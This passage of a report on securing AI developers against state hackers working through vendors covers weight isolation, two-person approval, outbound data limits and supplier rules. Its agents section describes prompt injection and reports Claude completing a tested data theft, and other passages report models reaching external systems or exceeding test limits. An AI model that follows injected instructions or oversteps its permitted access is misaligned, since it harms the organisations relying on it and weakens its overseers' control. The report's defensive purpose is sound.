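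Chinese companies have also tried to copy American models from the outside through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training their own model on them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the labs of using fake accounts and networks of proxies, which hide a user's location. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also said that China-based AI companies were distilling leading American models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

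This shows strong demand for the models' capabilities, but it is not evidence of break-ins, and the accused are companies rather than intelligence agencies. Distillation could even reduce the incentive to steal weights, since a company can learn a lot from a model's answers at much less risk. But it produces only an imperfect copy and reveals little about plans or failed experiments, so a company that wanted those would still have a reason to buy stolen research email.

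Chinese state hackers also want to use the models. One group used Anthropic's Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations and breached several of them, according to The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*. The group misused Claude without breaking into Anthropic. Hackers who want to use a model might need only a stolen customer account or a contractor's login.

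In December 2026, American officials suspected China-linked hackers of recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*). Officials believed the hackers used ARTEX, the set of AI agents that another Chinese group had used against ConnectWise's customers. These agencies resemble Silk Typhoon's known targets much more closely than an AI developer does, though this does not show that Silk Typhoon was responsible.

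The risk to AI developers' email is much easier to establish than the risk to their model weights. Silk Typhoon has already read customers' email through vendors, and an AI developer that gives a vendor the same permissions is open to the same method. Stealing weights would take further steps, and no published case shows the group attempting them. Those steps are harder if the developer keeps weights separate from its office systems, but outsiders can rarely check how completely it has done so.

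Silk Typhoon could gain access to an AI developer's data without setting out to attack one. If it stole Nightcopy's shared secret to read a law firm's email, the same secret would also give it access to Larkfield's tenant. The group could then look through the researchers' mail with almost no extra work and decide afterwards whether anyone would want it.

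## What can AI developers change in their vendor access and administrative tools?

Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, needs the same protections as Nightcopy's other customers, such as narrow permissions, regular key changes and logs kept long-term. It also needs additional protections because it holds model weights, gives AI agents access to its systems and keeps credentials for its customers' accounts.

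Many of the best-known proposals for protecting AI model weights come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation that interviewed more than 30 experts. The report describes five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to defend against insiders and capable hacking groups, level 4 against most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 against the most capable states' few top-priority operations. Defending against Silk Typhoon's known attacks on vendors would probably require level 4.

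### Separating the weights from the office

Larkfield can close the route the intruder took in the remote-support attack by moving the weights to a separate tenant with its own administrators. These administrators need accounts that do not come from the office tenant or synchronise with it, and separate computers that the office's remote-support and device-management tools cannot reach.

Larkfield can look for remaining routes by starting at the weights and working outwards:

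1. List every person and program that can read the weights or let somebody else read them.
2. Add anyone who can reset those people's passwords or sign-in methods, or add a secret to those programs.
3. Add any company whose software can run commands on the computers they use.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each new name until the list stops growing.

Someone who steals the credential of a vendor on the finished list may be able to reach the weights. Some entries are easy to miss, such as a reseller that still owns the cloud subscription it set up, or a code-hosting service that starts training jobs automatically. RAND was particularly concerned about emergency accounts that bypass the normal controls, because some belong to legal or other departments with little technical knowledge.

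RAND recommends giving no outside service access to the weights from level 3 upwards. This is hard for Larkfield to follow because it keeps its weights on Microsoft's machines. Confidential computing could partly solve this. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the key only to approved code, so even the cloud company's administrators cannot read the data. The experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

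Larkfield cannot simply lock the weights away, because a model works only when its weights are decrypted and loaded onto running computers, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains. RAND suggested three ways for researchers to use the weights without being able to copy them freely:

- They call a few approved functions, for example to send the model text and receive its reply.
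- They run any code they like beside the weights, but only a little data can leave.
- They work without restrictions in a guarded room whose computers have no outside connection.

Under the first two arrangements, an intruder who controls a researcher's laptop can still misuse the model but cannot quickly copy the weights. Under the third, the laptop has nothing to connect to.

### Two approvers and one stolen account

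Larkfield can also require two people to approve any request to read or copy the weights. If an intruder takes over the account of one approver, the head of infrastructure, the intruder can submit and approve a request from that account, but it won't go through until the head of security also approves it. She can first phone her colleague to ask what the request is for.

This protection fails if the intruder can supply her approval as well. An intruder with administrator rights over the approval system could reset her sign-in method, add a new approver or change the rule to require only one. Larkfield should therefore keep that system out of the office tenant too. The company must also close any route that skips approval, such as opening the storage directly.

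Vendor tools that both approvers use are a less obvious weakness. If an intruder has a one-in-twenty chance of taking over each approver's account in a year, and the two risks are independent, the chance of taking over both is one in 400. But if both approvers' laptops run the same remote-support program, an intruder who controls the support service can take over both accounts at once, and the chance rises towards one in twenty.

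Physical security keys help because a remote intruder cannot press the button on the key. A delay also helps by giving other people time to notice a change and object. For level 4, RAND recommended waiting at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code that controls access to the weights, in case an attacker who controls several employees' devices tries to propose and approve a change overnight.

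Anthropic uses two-party authorisation for access to its model weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older post, describes multi-person approval for access to storage containing weights, with permissions that expire unless renewed. Neither description covers what happens if an intruder controls both approvers' devices.

### Limits on outbound data

A developer can gain more time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

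An intruder may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models can work reasonably well with four bits per weight. If Larkfield stores 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy would be 250 gigabytes.

| Limit on outbound data | Full copy, one terabyte | Compressed copy, 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
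| 5 per cent of the full copy per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years |

The last two limits are examples from RAND. A limit of 10 megabits per second helps only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it within days. The lower limits could make a theft pointless, because the model would be obsolete before the intruder finished copying it.

Larkfield needs a cap on total output as well as a limit on each account. RAND suggested that researchers who run their own code beside the weights might each get one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. An intruder with one account would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, the size of the full copy. With all 50 accounts, which a stolen device-management credential might provide, the intruder could remove the full copy in 20 months and the compressed copy in five. The 50 allowances also add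 up to 60 times the total limit that RAND gives as an example for this kind of access, which is 1 per cent of the weights' size a year.

An intruder with enough cloud privileges may be able to change the cap if software enforces it, but cannot make a slow cable carry more data. For level 4, RAND recommended enforcing the cap in hardware.

Its experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on the system. A fast model might write 400 characters a second for one user, or about 12.6 gigabytes if it ran all year, so four such users would exhaust an allowance of 5 per cent of a terabyte. Larkfield could apply that limit to a store of unreleased weights, but not to the servers that answer customers.

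In 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outbound bandwidth that it called preliminary. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes an OpenAI statement that lists controls on outbound data among the company's safeguards. The limits in the table are examples, not either company's settings.

These transfer limits do not protect small files. At 10 megabits per second, a 100-kilobyte research memo can be sent out in less than a tenth of a second, and 50 megabytes of source code in 40 seconds. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, the memo takes only 15 minutes and a stolen password takes almost no time. The limit would not apply to Larkfield's office email, so an intruder using Nightcopy's secret could still read it.

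### AI agents with standing permissions

An agent that sorts Larkfield's email, edits its code or manages its cloud servers needs lasting permission to do so, as Nightcopy's backup program does. The backup program does the same job every night, but the agent decides what to do partly from the text it reads. An outsider could email an employee instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the outsider can use the agent's permissions without stealing a credential.

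Larkfield cannot rely on the agent to refuse. In an Anthropic exercise described by InfoQ (2026), Claude carried out the data theft being tested in 24 of 25 attempts. InfoQ concludes that restrictions on files and outbound connections must prevent credential theft even when a request appears to be authorised.

One such restriction is to keep credentials away from where the agent runs code. Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork, an agent for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, in a virtual machine with access to one selected workspace. The credentials stayed in the host computer's password store. Anthropic later moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine to make it more reliable, but the agent still ran code inside the virtual machine, according to InfoQ.

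Larkfield can also limit which websites an agent contacts, but an approved site is not always safe. If the agent is allowed to upload files to a storage service, an attacker could get it to upload them to the attacker's own account on that service. Using separate agents for separate jobs offers better protection. An agent that reads email from strangers should not be able to change code or assign cloud permissions.

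Agents can also exceed their limits without an outside attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions in its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Companies that test models are vendors too, and developers sometimes give them versions with weaker safeguards. Developers that limit their own agents therefore need to set similar limits for their testers.

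### When the developer is the vendor

AI developers also have access to other organisations' accounts. OpenAI's business customers can connect its products to Google Drive, SharePoint, GitHub and Outlook, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*. Such a service usually needs a token for each connection, as the Drift chatbot did. If 1,000 businesses each had 100 employees connect their email to Larkfield's assistant, Larkfield might hold 100,000 tokens.

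Those tokens could be more valuable to Silk Typhoon than the weights, since some of Larkfield's customers may be law firms and public bodies. Separating the weights would not protect the tokens, because the assistant has to use the tokens whenever a customer asks about a document.

Larkfield therefore has to take the precautions it would want from Nightcopy. It can divide the tokens among isolated stores and prepare a way to revoke them all quickly. It should also apply the outward search described above to the token stores. If a remote-support vendor can control the computer of an engineer who manages those stores, an intruder could move from that vendor to Larkfield and on to Larkfield's customers.

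### From RAND's recommendations to company policies

RAND's advice on vendors becomes stricter at each security level. At level 2, the security team reviews every new vendor. At level 3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must show that its security is as good as the developer's own. At level 4, sensitive machines run only approved applications, and RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail the review because they depend on so much other software. Level 5 allows only software written by the developer or an extremely reliable supplier.

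To guard against insider threats, RAND recommended background checks on all employees, screening every six months for those with access to weights, and an easy way for staff to report concerns. Colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data, according to a US Defense Department report that RAND cited. Larkfield would have to extend these checks to contractors, since a contractor's employee was the person whose access reportedly gave a Discord group access to Claude Mythos Preview.

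The three developers have since published different kinds of information:

| Developer | What it publishes | How binding it is | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Controls on weight access, outbound data and the programs that staff computers may run | A commitment to keep protections at least as strong; isolated systems are a goal | External review of some risk reports |
| OpenAI | Security terms for suppliers, and some details of how it controls access to weights | The terms bind suppliers by contract | Yearly independent audits of suppliers |
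| Google DeepMind | Security levels matched to what its models can do | The company's own framework | Limited, according to one analysis |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security aimed at attackers without state backing. Silk Typhoon is therefore not the main kind of attacker it covers, but many of the same controls would hinder the group.

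Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include central control of third-party applications and, for more dangerous models, roughly RAND's security level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to all of them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts the company's existing protections among its unilateral commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that even the supposed commitments leave the company to judge its own arguments.

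In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews check the company's reasoning about risk, whereas a test of vendor access would have an auditor try to reach the model weights through a vendor's account.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the most detail about what it requires of suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires them to keep OpenAI's data separate from other customers' data, check access permissions at least quarterly and hold subcontractors to equally strict terms. OpenAI can inspect a supplier's records and facilities, and the supplier must report an actual or suspected incident within 48 hours of becoming aware of it.

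That deadline leaves a gap because the terms define an incident by its effect on OpenAI's data or the supplier's systems for handling it. A supplier that has found an intruder but does not yet suspect that OpenAI is affected could reasonably wait to report it. Something similar may explain why BeyondTrust notified the Treasury three days after other customers. Even 48 hours is long, since some attackers can gain privileged access in less than three hours.

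The yearly audits follow general standards and are evidence that a supplier has the expected controls, but a supplier could probably pass one and still hold a single key that works for every customer. OpenAI would need to ask directly about such a key, and its right to inspect suppliers allows it to do so. It has not published results from any such inspections.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the new version raises security against misuse to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. RAND's level 2 includes vendor reviews, but RAND bans outside services with access to weights only from level 3.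 According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, an earlier version of Google's framework reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams.

Google may depend less on outside vendors than the other two, because it makes its own cloud and office software. But according to the analysis, the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

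No public audit has come to light that tests whether a vendor-managed account could reach the weights at any of the three companies.

### Legal duties

The law requires less than RAND recommended. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law specifically requires two approvers, a limit on outbound data or a ban on vendor access, so developers have considerable freedom to decide what is enough.

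A US Justice Department rule restricts access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data by China and other designated countries. OpenAI's supplier terms require companies that handle such data for it to confirm that they are neither based in one of these countries nor at least half owned from there. This limits whom OpenAI may share data with, but does little to stop an intruder from stealing data from a supplier that meets the conditions.

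### Should developers run their own tools?

A developer that runs its own remote-support server no longer depends on a vendor's key that may also work for other customers. An intruder would have to attack the developer directly and could not reach it by chance while pursuing another target. In the 2024 BeyondTrust breach, running its own server would have helped the Treasury more than anything it could have done on its own computers.

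A vendor with thousands of customers can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. BeyondTrust's hosted customers got the October 2026 patch without having to install it, and Microsoft spotted the intruder at Commvault before Commvault did. A developer that leaves such services may lose specialists who watch for attacks day and night. If it writes its own tool, it also has no other users to find its flaws.

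RAND thought organisations with modest security budgets should use established products, because replacements they built themselves would probably introduce more flaws than they removed. From level 3 up, it favoured more in-house work built on well-established components.

The sensible choice for Larkfield probably varies by tool. It has good reason to run its own tools for administering weight storage, where it has few machines to patch and a theft would do the most damage. Running its own payroll or email would add much more work for less benefit. It could also keep a specialist company monitoring the weight systems by sending it copies of logs, without letting the company's software run commands on those systems.

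### How much separation can research bear?

The main argument for strict separation is that nobody can undo the theft of model weights, whereas Larkfield can revoke a stolen key. Google DeepMind (2025) points out that someone with the weights can remove most safeguards. Preventing that might be worth a few weeks of slower research.

But strict separation may set developers back by much more than a few weeks. RAND acknowledged that many tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so separation could obstruct safety research as well as other work. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. If the rules make ordinary work too slow, researchers may also get around them by making unofficial copies of the weights, which would be easier to steal than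 the original.

Anthropic has begun to measure how extreme security affects its work. Its *Previous goals* (2026) includes a February 2026 plan to imitate its main work on a very small scale under such security. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones "in the near future", though it had put less effort into the physical security such a system would need. It has not published how much the restrictions slowed its work.

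Finished models are probably easier to isolate than research systems. A finished model needs only a narrow connection for questions and answers, whereas researchers keep changing the code and need to see what happens inside. Larkfield could isolate its customer-facing servers first, then give researchers restricted access to the weights and reserve the guarded room for work that needs fuller access.
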